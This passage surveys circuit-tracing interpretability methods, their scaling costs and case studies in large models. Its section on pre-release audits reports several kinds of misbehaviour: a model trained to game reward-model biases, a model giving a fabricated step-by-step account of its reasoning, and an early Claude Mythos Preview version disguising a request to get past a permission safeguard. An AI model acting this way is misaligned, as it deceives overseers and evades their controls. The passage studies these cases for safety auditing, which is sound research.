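The training objective encourages this shortcut. The penalty depends on the combined length of a feature's write vectors. One feature that writes vectors of length 1 to four layers has a combined length of √4, or 2, while four features that each write one such vector have a total length of 4. An early feature that is already active adds less to the penalty by writing to a later layer than a new feature in that layer would. An obvious remedy is to penalise each write vector separately, but the researchers hadn't tested it systematically. They also suggest letting features write only to the next few layers.

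A model with 16 possible inputs is much easier to replace with a lookup table than a language model is. Still, preliminary evidence from real models is consistent with the result from the 16-input model. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had active features spread evenly across layers.

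The two tools also produced different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" as the next word in the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features also responded to verb lists in unrelated text, and steering them negatively changed the prediction to "selling". The CLT's graph had no such features and suggested that the model had memorised the licence. The steering result supports the per-layer explanation, but nobody knows the true mechanism.

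Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025), an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, considered a layer that computes the absolute value of each number in its input separately, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on varied inputs learned exactly these two parts. Olah then made 5 percent of the training inputs identical, with a 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. Training penalizes one active feature less than three, so the transcoder learned an extra feature for this one input, even though the original layer processes it like any other.

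The difference is visible in the local slopes. In the original layer, changing the first input affects only the first output, but the extra feature makes each of the three outputs depend on all three inputs. Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's slopes and the layer's, and the extra feature disappeared. He presents this as an early idea with low confidence. He also expects an exact match to be undesirable in a real model, where superposition may blur the slopes.

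### A replication on GPT-2 small

In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic announced a public version of the method and said the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps. The software library, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), works with several open models, including versions of Gemma 3 with up to 27 billion weights. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, jointly published replications and extensions.

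Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is especially informative because it used the year-completion task on which Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC. The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". In 2023, other researchers had found neurons in GPT-2 small that lower the logits of years before the starting year and raise those of later years. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on the same model. On average, 79 features were active per token, and the replacement model's token accuracy was 59 percent.

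The researchers built a graph for the 1711 prompt and took the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers. They then varied the starting year over about a hundred values and recorded which end years each feature promoted. These are some of the features they singled out:

| Feature | Starting years for which it contributes | End years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all | Mainly those above 60 |
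| 461858 | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Those around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low ones, even if they are too early |
| 399423 | Odd ones | Even ones |

Many of the features were relevant and readable, and the team found them without the long series of experiments that produced the original result. One surprising feature, 399423, is most active in ordinary text just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons", so it may represent opposition in general.

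But the features didn't reproduce the known mechanism cleanly. The neurons found in 2023 respond to the starting year across its range, whereas feature 425104 largely ignores it and promotes 62 even after a starting year of 90. Other features work only for a narrow range of starting years, and Goodfire notes that they look more like special-case lookups. A CLT that learned shortcuts might produce such features, but the result could also come from the experiment's method in two ways. Selecting features on a single prompt favours those specific to the year 11. The analysis also measured only what each feature writes directly to the logits, so it missed any comparison computed by several features together.

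## What tracing costs as models grow

Most of the circuits described so far come from GPT-2 small or from models with a few billion weights, while the largest open models have a trillion. Tracing a larger model takes more computation, storage and human time, and these requirements grow at different rates. Some questions about circuits are also computationally hard, so faster hardware would help very little in the worst case.

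### Computation

A model's published dimensions show how many heads and neurons it has. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the version with 8 billion weights as having 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 neurons. The version with 70 billion weights has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and 28,672 neurons. A model with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of parts.

| Model | Heads | Neurons | Pairs of heads | Pairs of neurons |
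|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 36,864 | 10,296 | 680 million |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,024 | 458,752 | 524,000 | 105 billion |
| Llama 3 70B | 5,120 | 2,293,760 | 13 million | 2.6 trillion |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,128 | 6,709,248 | 130 million | 22.5 trillion |

Patching neurons one at a time takes one run per neuron, so the 70-billion-weight model needs five times as many runs as the 8-billion-weight one. Each run also takes about nine times as much compute, because the compute per run is roughly proportional to the number of weights. The total compute therefore grows about 44-fold. A gradient estimate takes one backward pass regardless of the number of neurons, so the compute it needs grows only about ninefold.

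Kimi K2 Thinking is even larger, with a trillion weights, and all but one of its 61 layers contain experts. Its model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, lists 384 experts in each of these layers and 2,048 neurons in each expert, which makes about 47 million neurons across the model. NVIDIA (2025) lists eight selected experts and one shared expert per token, so about 1.1 million of these neurons run on any one token. A neuron can matter at one word and not at another, so a 20-token prompt has about 22 million neuron activations to patch. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports a speed of 14,000 tokens a second for this model on a server with eight GPUs. If patched runs were as fast, patching every activation separately would take about nine hours, and patching every pair would take about 11,000 years. Researchers could still check single neurons exactly on a few important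 prompts, but they couldn't search exhaustively for neurons that back each other up.

To build an attribution graph, Ameisen and colleagues run one backward pass for each active feature. With about a hundred active features per token, a 20-token prompt needs about 2,000 passes.

The number of edges grows faster. An edge can join two features if the source is in an earlier layer and at the same or an earlier token. Twenty tokens form 210 such pairs of positions, counting each token paired with itself. With 100 features per token, each pair of positions has 10,000 pairs of features. If the features are spread evenly over 17 layers, the source is in the earlier layer in 47 percent of these pairs. That gives about a million edges, not counting those from error nodes and token embeddings.

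| Prompt length in tokens | Active features | Possible edges between features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 260,000 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 990,000 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 3.9 million |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 2.4 billion |

For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start at the output, trace back from the most influential nodes first, and stop at a set number of nodes. A larger model doesn't necessarily have a larger graph, because the transcoder's training penalty controls how many features are active. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they raised this penalty as they made the transcoder larger, because the number of active features would otherwise have risen.

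Explaining attention adds many more terms. If each position has a hundred active features, every attention score has 10,000 terms, one for each pair of features across the two positions. For a 20-token prompt, a model with 1,024 heads, like Llama 3 8B, would have about two billion terms in total.

### Data and engineering

Neurons are already part of the model, but to trace learned features, researchers must first train an SAE or a transcoder on activations from a large amount of text. According to Goodfire, tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a small model, while a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking needs billions.

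Goodfire saved the residual stream at one layer of this model for 3 billion tokens, which took about 33 terabytes after compression, or about 11,000 bytes per token. The stream has 7,168 numbers at each token. At two bytes per number, that is 14,336 bytes before compression, so compression would have saved about a quarter.

At the same rate, all 61 layers would take about 2,000 terabytes. A cross-layer transcoder learns from both the input and the output of every MLP layer, which would double that to about 4,000 terabytes. The model already computes every layer, so using them all requires no extra computation from it, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that the network traffic grows with the number of layers. At Goodfire's speed, one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking produces about 150 megabytes a second on each server, and all 61 would produce more than 9 gigabytes a second.

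Collecting the activations took six hours on ten servers, or 480 GPU-hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken nearly a week. To save time, Goodfire modified an inference server, which is software that runs a model for many users at once. This software rearranges the work to keep the GPUs busy, which makes it harder to tell which activation belongs to which word.

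For example, the server batches unrelated texts by joining their tokens into a single list, so three texts of 5, 3 and 4 tokens come out as 12 activation vectors in a row. It also cuts long texts into chunks, so the activations for one document can arrive in several batches. Goodfire's software records the source and position of every token so it can put each text back together.

Sharding causes a different problem. The server splits Kimi K2 Thinking across eight GPUs, each of which holds a slice of the weights and computes part of each result. Copying these partial results would produce fragments that have to be combined, while copying from every GPU after the exchange of results would produce eight identical copies. Goodfire copies the residual stream just after the GPUs have combined the MLP layer's contribution. This is simple and suits an SAE trained on the stream, but it doesn't record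 individual neurons' activations, which are spread across the GPUs.

Two further choices kept the GPUs from sitting idle. The model processed existing texts instead of generating new ones, because it can process all the tokens of an existing text together but has to generate new tokens one at a time. The software also copied activations to spare GPU memory first, then moved them to disk in the background.

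Mixture-of-experts layers hardly affect collecting activations from the residual stream, which has 7,168 numbers whichever experts the model uses, but they matter more for tracing inside the experts. If the router spread tokens evenly, each selectable expert would process one token in 48, so 3 billion tokens would provide about 62 million examples per expert, and rarely used experts would have fewer. Patching a component can also make a later router choose different experts. A gradient doesn't capture this switch, because it measures only the effect of small changes with the same experts in use.

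Inference servers normally run models forwards only, so Goodfire's speed doesn't carry over to methods that need a backward pass.

Training the auxiliary network can take much more compute than collecting its data. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute needed for cross-layer transcoders on two open Google models, in hours on an Nvidia H100 GPU.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Arithmetic operations | H100 hours |
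|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

The larger model has about 4.5 times as many weights, but training its transcoder takes 18 times as much compute. More features and more training tokens account for a factor of 7.5. The rest comes mainly from the model's greater width and depth, which give every feature longer vectors and more layers to write to. Training usually takes about six operations per weight for each token, so these estimates imply transcoders with roughly 63 billion and 380 billion weights, far more than the models they are meant to explain.

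The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the computation needed for Kimi K2 Thinking. The model has 61 layers, so each feature would have one read vector and an average of 31 write vectors, or about 229,000 weights. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. A transcoder for Kimi K2 Thinking with as many features, trained on as many tokens, would have nearly 7 trillion weights and take about 370,000 H100 hours to train, or more than six months on 80 GPUs. That is less than 2 percent of the computation budgeted for training Llama 3 405B, so a company that trains such models could do this more easily than an outside group.

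Better software might lower this estimate considerably. Most features are inactive on any token, and Ameisen and colleagues calculate that skipping them could in principle reduce the computation by a factor of up to half the number of layers. But cross-layer transcoders already move far more data over the network between GPUs than per-layer transcoders do, and skipping inactive features would make them depend even more on that network. Per-layer transcoders also have fewer weights for the same number of features, but with equal training compute, cross-layer transcoders did as well or better on the measures Ameisen and colleagues used.

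### Human labour

Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. According to a Neuronpedia podcast, an experienced researcher needs about two hours to analyse one prompt. A graph explains only one token, so reading a separate graph for every token of a 500-token answer would take 1,000 hours, about half a working year.

Labelling the features is a bigger task. At one minute each, 30 million features would take a person 500,000 hours. Researchers can reduce the work by labelling only the features that appear in a graph, but features in larger transcoders tend to be more specific, which leaves more near-duplicates to group.

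Language models can write the labels, but Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable and used automated ones only as a starting point. People make mistakes too. In a study of two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers could check every feature on the full set of problems, and they found that they had mislabelled several by looking only at examples from ordinary text. For instance, they had labelled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, when it was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect such errors to be worse for features related to refusing requests, where nobody can list all the possible cases.

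Tests by Tigges and colleagues suggest that automated labels have improved since then, but even small error rates add up over a graph. If 95 percent of labels were right and errors were independent, a graph with 55 nodes would have about three wrong labels on average, and only a 6 percent chance of having none.

Grouping features is harder to automate because the right groups depend on the prompt. The "Digital" features in the "DAG" graph might not belong together in a sentence about digital cameras. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their write vectors and by their connections in the graph, but neither was enough.

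Another approach tests each feature on short prompts that isolate one concept, such as "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas", and groups features that respond in similar ways. On five short English prompts in Gemma 2 2B, grouping made the graphs easier to read but left out part of the explanation, reducing the average replacement score from 0.70 to 0.54 and the completeness score from 0.90 to 0.83. When the prompt named a different city, only about 64 percent of the features carried over. The method also failed on a French prompt when the test prompts were in English. A person still had to approve the list of concepts, and the tests didn't include interventions on the groups.

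Some explanations also require features that the graph doesn't show. A model may give an answer because one feature suppressed another that would have prevented that answer, but an attribution graph normally contains only active features. Ameisen and colleagues can add an inactive feature if they already suspect it matters, and they find candidates by comparing similar prompts. A larger transcoder has more inactive features to search, and tens of millions can be inactive on a single prompt.

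### Finding the smallest circuit

Small circuits are easier to read than large ones, so many search methods look for the smallest set of parts that still reproduces a behaviour. Trying every set is impossible, since even 300 neurons have about 10⁹⁰ subsets. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method always solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They know of no such method for NP-hard problems, and most believe none exists.

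*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classified many questions about circuits in this way, using multilayer perceptrons with neurons as the parts. A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that, run alone, gives the same output as the whole network.

| Question | For one input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
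| Can ablating at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most k neurons produce the output of another input? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive every removal of up to k neurons from a set H? | Hard in general, tractable if H is small | Hard in general, tractable if H and the number of input neurons are small |
| Which sufficient circuit has at least one neuron it can't do without? | Tractable | Unknown |

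An NP-complete problem is NP-hard, but a proposed solution is quick to check. Checking whether a circuit gives the right output for one input takes a single run. Checking it for every possible input is itself hard, because a network's 100 on-or-off inputs can be set in about 10³⁰ ways. This difference helps explain why a circuit can look faithful on a set of test prompts and fail on others.

Unless widely held assumptions in the field are wrong, no tractable method can guarantee even an approximation of the smallest sufficient circuit, whether to within a fixed number of neurons or as close in proportion as the user likes. The problem also stays intractable if the method is allowed to fail in a small share of cases, or if the network is shallow.

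Earlier work had suggested that such results were likely. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied which parts of an input are enough to fix a decision. The smallest such set is easy to find for a perceptron, the simplest kind of network, but hard for a network with several layers. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is hard even with a single hidden layer.

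The tractable question in the last row of the table concerns quasi-minimal circuits. These are sufficient circuits with at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal changes the output. To find one, a researcher can put all the neurons in order and keep only the first half. If the output stays the same, the researcher next keeps the first quarter, and otherwise the first three quarters. Repeating this narrows the search to a number k where the first k neurons are enough but the first k − 1 are not, so neuron k is a breaking point. The search takes about 19 tests for the 458,752 neurons of Llama 3 8B and about 22 for the 70-billion-weight model. But the resulting circuit may contain many other neurons that contribute nothing.

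*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how much larger such a circuit can be than the smallest one. Its example has six parts, which compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0. The output is 1 when an odd number of these parts are 1. The repeated parts cancel, so the output always equals x₂.

| Parts kept | What the circuit guarantees | Tests needed for n parts |
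|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Removing at least one particular part breaks it | About log n |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Removing any single part breaks it | Up to about n² |
| 2 and 4 | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | About n, if adding parts never breaks a working circuit |
| 1 | No smaller circuit works | Can grow exponentially |

Part 1 is a correct circuit on its own, but a search that starts with parts 1, 2 and 3 and removes one part at a time can't find it, because removing any one of the three makes the circuit fail. Language models don't always meet the condition in the third row either, since adding a negative name mover to a circuit can lower its score. Even the guarantee for single removals is impractical for the neurons of Llama 3 8B, where n² is about 210 billion tests.

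Adolfi and colleagues use these results to explain the mixed record of automatic searches such as ACDC. ACDC finishes in a tractable number of steps, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. It is better suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why its results can contain unnecessary parts and vary between tasks.

These theorems describe the hardest possible networks, and trained networks may be easier to analyse. A proof of hardness typically constructs a network that encodes a difficult logic puzzle, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce one. Many NP-complete problems also have solvers that work well on practical cases, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating questions about single inputs into a form these solvers can handle. The theorems also concern exact agreement with the network's output and circuits of bounded or minimal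 size, while a researcher may be satisfied with a readable circuit that preserves most of a behaviour.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing searches often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. Later results are more encouraging. For example, Arora and colleagues found a 200-neuron agreement circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. Nobody has shown that it is the smallest possible circuit, but it is small enough to study.

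Hadad and colleagues provide more direct evidence from small image networks. They computed a lower limit on the size of any circuit that met their conditions. This calculation includes an NP-complete step, but modern solvers often handle it efficiently. In some runs, a simple search that removed one part at a time found a circuit exactly at the lower limit, so no smaller circuit could meet the conditions, even though finding a smallest circuit is hard in the worst case.

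The same researchers also measured what it takes to prove that a circuit is faithful. They used a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's output over a range of inputs, to check that a circuit's output stayed close to the network's for every small change to an image. They compared these circuits with ones tested only on samples.

| Image data | Sampling: seconds per circuit | Sampling: robust circuits | Verifier: seconds per circuit | Verifier: robust circuits |
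|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, everyday objects | 0.23 | 46.5% | 2,971 | 100% |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.31 | 19.2% | 612 | 100% |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 0.11 | 27.6% | 991 | 100% |
| TaxiNet, aircraft taxiing | 0.01 | 9.5% | 180 | 100% |

The verified circuits were only slightly larger, but each took 3 to 50 minutes to find. When the proof had to cover a continuous range of patched activations instead, a CIFAR-10 circuit took about an hour and a half. Verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, so claims about circuits in large language models still depend on the prompts and replacement activations that researchers choose to test.

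## What tracing has shown in large models

Researchers developed most circuit-tracing methods on GPT-2 small. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried them on the 70-billion-weight Chinchilla, which is more than 500 times as large. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers exam subjects from biology to accounting. To answer one, a model has to work out which option is right and then name its letter. Versions of Chinchilla with 1 and 7 billion weights picked the right letter 25 and 26 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would, while the full model did so 68 percent of the time. The researchers therefore had no small model in which to study this behaviour first.

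### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

The researchers studied how the model turns the right answer into a letter, not how it knows that answer. On 128 questions from topics that Chinchilla handled well, they measured how much each attention head and MLP layer directly raised the correct letter's logit relative to the average for A, B, C and D. Of the 5,200 heads and MLP layers, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80 percent of the positive contributions. When the researchers copied the activations of all 45 from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the letter that was right for the first question.

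The most informative of the 45 were the "correct letter" heads. At the end of the prompt, these heads attend to the label of the right option and copy it to the output. They depend on other heads, called content gatherers, which carry information from the text of the right option to the end of the prompt. The correct letter heads attend to the labels and not to the text of the options. This rules out another design that would have been just as plausible beforehand, in which the model attaches each label to its option's text and later reads the label from there.

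Lieberum and colleagues also patched the 45 components one at a time and found that the two with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects. They had no satisfying explanation, but suspected that later layers may weaken logits that are too strong, or that backup heads distort the results.

The researchers then asked what the correct letter heads look for. They compressed the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions, and the heads worked as well as before. In the compressed space, the keys for each of the four labels formed a separate cluster. This suggested that the heads search for something like "the second item in a list" rather than the letter B.

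The correct letter heads seem to respond partly to an item's place in a list and partly to the specific letters A to D. Replacing the line breaks with semicolons or deleting the prompt's introductory sentence made little difference. But with random capital letters in place of A, B, C and D, the compressed queries and keys recovered only a third to a half of the effect on the model's loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly at the task, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions, but they were shorter.

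The Chinchilla study shows that locating components and working out what they compute are separate problems. Direct logit attribution and patching worked on a model with 70 billion weights much as they do on a small one. The resulting description of the heads matched their behavior on ordinary exam questions but failed to predict the effect of a small format change. It also covered only the last steps of the computation, because the researchers had not confirmed every earlier connection.

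### Circuits across training and model size

Tracing large models would be much easier if they used the same circuits as small ones. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) examined whether they do in Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data, with 154 copies of each saved during training. They traced circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. For each saved copy, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance on a task.

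The types of head involved were largely the same at every model size. In the indirect-object task, name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training regardless of model size, at about the time the model learned the task. But individual heads did not keep their roles. In the 160-million-weight model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion, and other heads took its place.

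The researchers used path patching to measure how much of the task each step of the known circuit explained, to see whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. The shares stayed stable through training and were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that write the answer. The same steps also explained much of the behaviour in larger models, with some differences. For instance, the 160-million-weight model did not use duplicate-token heads, though the others did. In Pythia, heads that lower the logits of repeated names also help with the task, whereas their counterparts in GPT-2 small work against the right answer.

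A list of heads from one model is therefore a poor guide to another model, or even to the same model later in training, but a description of what the heads do carries over better. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components. The correlation between model size and number of components was 0.72 for indirect objects and for subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for completing a range of years, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns.

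These results cover one family of models and four tasks simple enough for small models to learn. Tigges and colleagues didn't trace circuits in the 6.9- and 12-billion-weight Pythia models because it would have taken too much computation, and they expect that harder tasks could allow a greater variety of algorithms. Their approach can't be used to study multiple-choice answering in Chinchilla, because the smaller Chinchilla models don't have that behaviour.

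### Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied attribution graphs to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested each graph by changing features in the original model, and they regard a change in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer, or it could first find the state and then its capital. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the capital-naming features largely unchanged, and led the model to answer with other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-naming features produced answers that were not capitals.

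In the strongest test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin", but it is hard to explain why it would name California's capital unless it uses the state to find the answer. Substituting places that aren't US states also worked but sometimes needed larger changes. The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine the two-step route with a memorised shortcut.

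**Planning a rhyme.** Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active on the line break, before the second line began. The "rabbit" features also influenced the word "like" in the middle of the line, which introduces the comparison with a rabbit. The researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, since a language model produces one token at a time.

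To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature at different tokens. The final word was affected only when they made this change at the line break. In 25 randomly chosen poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break and let the model write the whole line. The model ended the line with the added word in 70 percent of cases, often with a different sentence leading up to it. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder misses some of these features or the model doesn't always plan.

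**Addition.** For 36 + 59, the graph has two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other computes the last digit, 5, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the right answer.

The 6-and-9 feature is also active in texts with no visible sum. In one citation of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year of volume 36. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is better evidence than explicit sums alone, because it shows that the model uses the same feature for addition even when the text doesn't ask for arithmetic.

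When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the graph shows no such procedure. A model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations in its training text and learns to do arithmetic separately, so its explanation may not match the method it uses.

The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they had labelled as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. Across a larger set of translated paragraphs, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did. If larger models reuse more of their parts, researchers may be able to reuse more of their explanations too. But only 10 of the 27 features appeared in all three pruned graphs, and one important step in the French example passed through attention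 patterns, which the method couldn't trace.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that this figure is hard to measure precisely, that they published the successful cases, and that even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They also chose which prompts to study, so the figure doesn't estimate the success rate in ordinary use. The graphs are best read as proof that a particular mechanism exists and matters on particular prompts.

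### Audits before release

Some of the Haiku study's cases come closer to what a safety audit needs. In one, the researchers examined a model that others had deliberately trained to seek high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a model's answers during training. The training documents described several biases of these systems, including rating recipes higher when they contain chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate".

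The graph showed that features for reward-model biases only weakly promoted the answer "chocolate". Features for ordinary cooking topics, such as herbs, had stronger direct connections to it, so training seemed to have created a separate habit of naming chocolate that didn't depend on the goal of pleasing the reward model. Even so, suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". These features were also active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the biases were irrelevant.

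In another case, the model received a suggested answer to a problem and wrote out steps that appeared to arrive at it. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggestion to choose an intermediate value that would lead to it, so the written steps misrepresented where that value came from.

Even so, Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would probably miss important safety-relevant computation. They say that an audit with attribution graphs that found nothing wrong should only modestly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous.

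Anthropic has since used these tools on models it was about to release. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its safety tests, reports that Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs as practical tools in the alignment assessment. Anthropic also tried sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

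The published findings for Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of Anthropic's *System Card* (7 April 2026), rely on a simpler kind of trace than an attribution graph. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to estimate how much each feature influenced an action. This can rank the features by influence, but it doesn't show the steps that connect them, which an attribution graph does.

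The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes an episode in which an automatic safeguard stopped an early version of the model from starting a process with elevated permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get around it by disguising the request. During this and similar episodes, features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active, even where the model's outputs and written reasoning were ambiguous. Anthropic concluded that these early versions were aware that their actions were deceptive.

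The features add evidence, because the same outputs could have come from a model that had misunderstood the block. But they support a weaker conclusion than Anthropic draws. A feature labelled "concealment" may respond to the topic of concealment as well as to an intention to conceal. A better test of the feature's role in the decision would be to change it and see whether the model still disguised its request.

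*Section 4a*, another summary of the card, reports that internal signs of rule-breaking regularly appeared when the written reasoning contained none, and that a 24-hour assessment before Anthropic began using the model internally missed the most concerning behaviours. In this instance, looking inside the model helped more to explain troubling episodes than to find them in advance. The same kind of internal analysis was a routine part of the assessment described in the system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7.

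Anthropic's leading models were probably the largest anyone had traced by the end of 2026, but the company doesn't publish their sizes. Among models of known size, Chinchilla is still one of the largest in which researchers have traced a behaviour to individual attention heads and tested the result. Goodfire's work on Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion weights, recorded activations but didn't trace decisions. Goodfire's study of individual neurons used a smaller model, with 35 billion weights.

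### Following influence through long responses

Models also now write more before answering. A reasoning model may produce thousands of tokens of reasoning, each requiring its own pass through the network. The answer then depends mainly on this reasoning and only indirectly on the user's text. A backward pass from the answer can follow information between positions, but any credit that reaches the embedding of a reasoning token stops there, because the model chose that token in an earlier pass and then received it back as input.

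Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured what this does to AttnLRP. They gave Qwen3-8B a long text with several linked facts to find. As the reasoning grew longer, the share of credit going to reasoning tokens rose from about 80 percent to over 90 percent. Over the same range, the share of important input tokens that AttnLRP ranked in the top tenth of the input fell from 26 percent to below the 10 percent expected from a random ranking.

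A natural remedy is to trace in stages, first from the answer to the reasoning and then from the important reasoning tokens to the input. Ordinary methods explain one token at a time, so tracing a span of M tokens in a text of N tokens takes on the order of M × N operations. Tracing just a few hundred tokens of reasoning this way took hours on one GPU.

#### FlashTrace

Pan and colleagues propose FlashTrace, which explains a whole span at once. A source token contributes its value vector, transformed by the head's output matrix and multiplied by the attention it receives. The transformed vector is the same for every later token that attends to the source, so the method can add the attention weights first and multiply the vector once. If three tokens in the span attend to the source with weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, it multiplies the vector by 0.6. The amount of computation then grows with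 N and hardly depends on the length of the span.

To score the contribution, FlashTrace measures how much smaller the span's combined vector Y would be without the source's part Z:

score = max(0, |Y| − |Y − Z|)

Here the size of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If Y is (4, −2) and Z is (3, 1), removing Z leaves (1, −3), so the size falls from 6 to 4 and the score is 2. If removing Z would make the vector larger, the score is zero, so the method doesn't record evidence against an answer.

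The second stage starts from the reasoning tokens, each weighted by the credit it received in the first. Suppose 10 percent of the answer's credit goes to the input and 90 percent to the reasoning, and 40 percent of the credit from the important reasoning tokens then goes to the input. The input's total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. More stages would pass on the rest, but Pan and colleagues found one additional stage sufficient in their main experiments.

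FlashTrace traced a 5,000-token target in under 20 seconds, while the fastest existing method, information flow routes, took more than 38 minutes. Adding up a whole span loses little accuracy. On a task that requires combining several facts, FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for tracing every reasoning token separately, and its errors were 6 to 10 percent higher on two measures. Its score measures how much information a token passes on, not the token's direct causal effect, so the researchers checked the rankings by deleting tokens.

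#### DeltaTrace

*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from an intervention instead, masking chosen input tokens. It holds the model's response fixed and adds up the log-probabilities of all the response's tokens, including the reasoning, with and without the mask. It then divides the difference between the two totals among the masked tokens. Tokens that supported the response get positive shares, and tokens that opposed it get negative ones. The shares add up exactly to the measured difference, which is a form of conservation.

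DeltaTrace uses two forward runs and one modified backward pass. It replaces each local slope with a ratio of actual changes, as DeepLIFT does for single neurons. Products need a different rule because both factors may change, so DeltaTrace multiplies each factor's change by the average of the other factor. Suppose undoing a mask raises a head's attention to a token from 0.2 to 0.6 and the token's value from 5 to 10. The change in value is 5 and the average attention is 0.4, so the value is credited with 2. The change in attention is 0.4 and the average value is 7.5, so the attention is credited with 3. These credits add up to the product's full change of 5, from 1 to 6.

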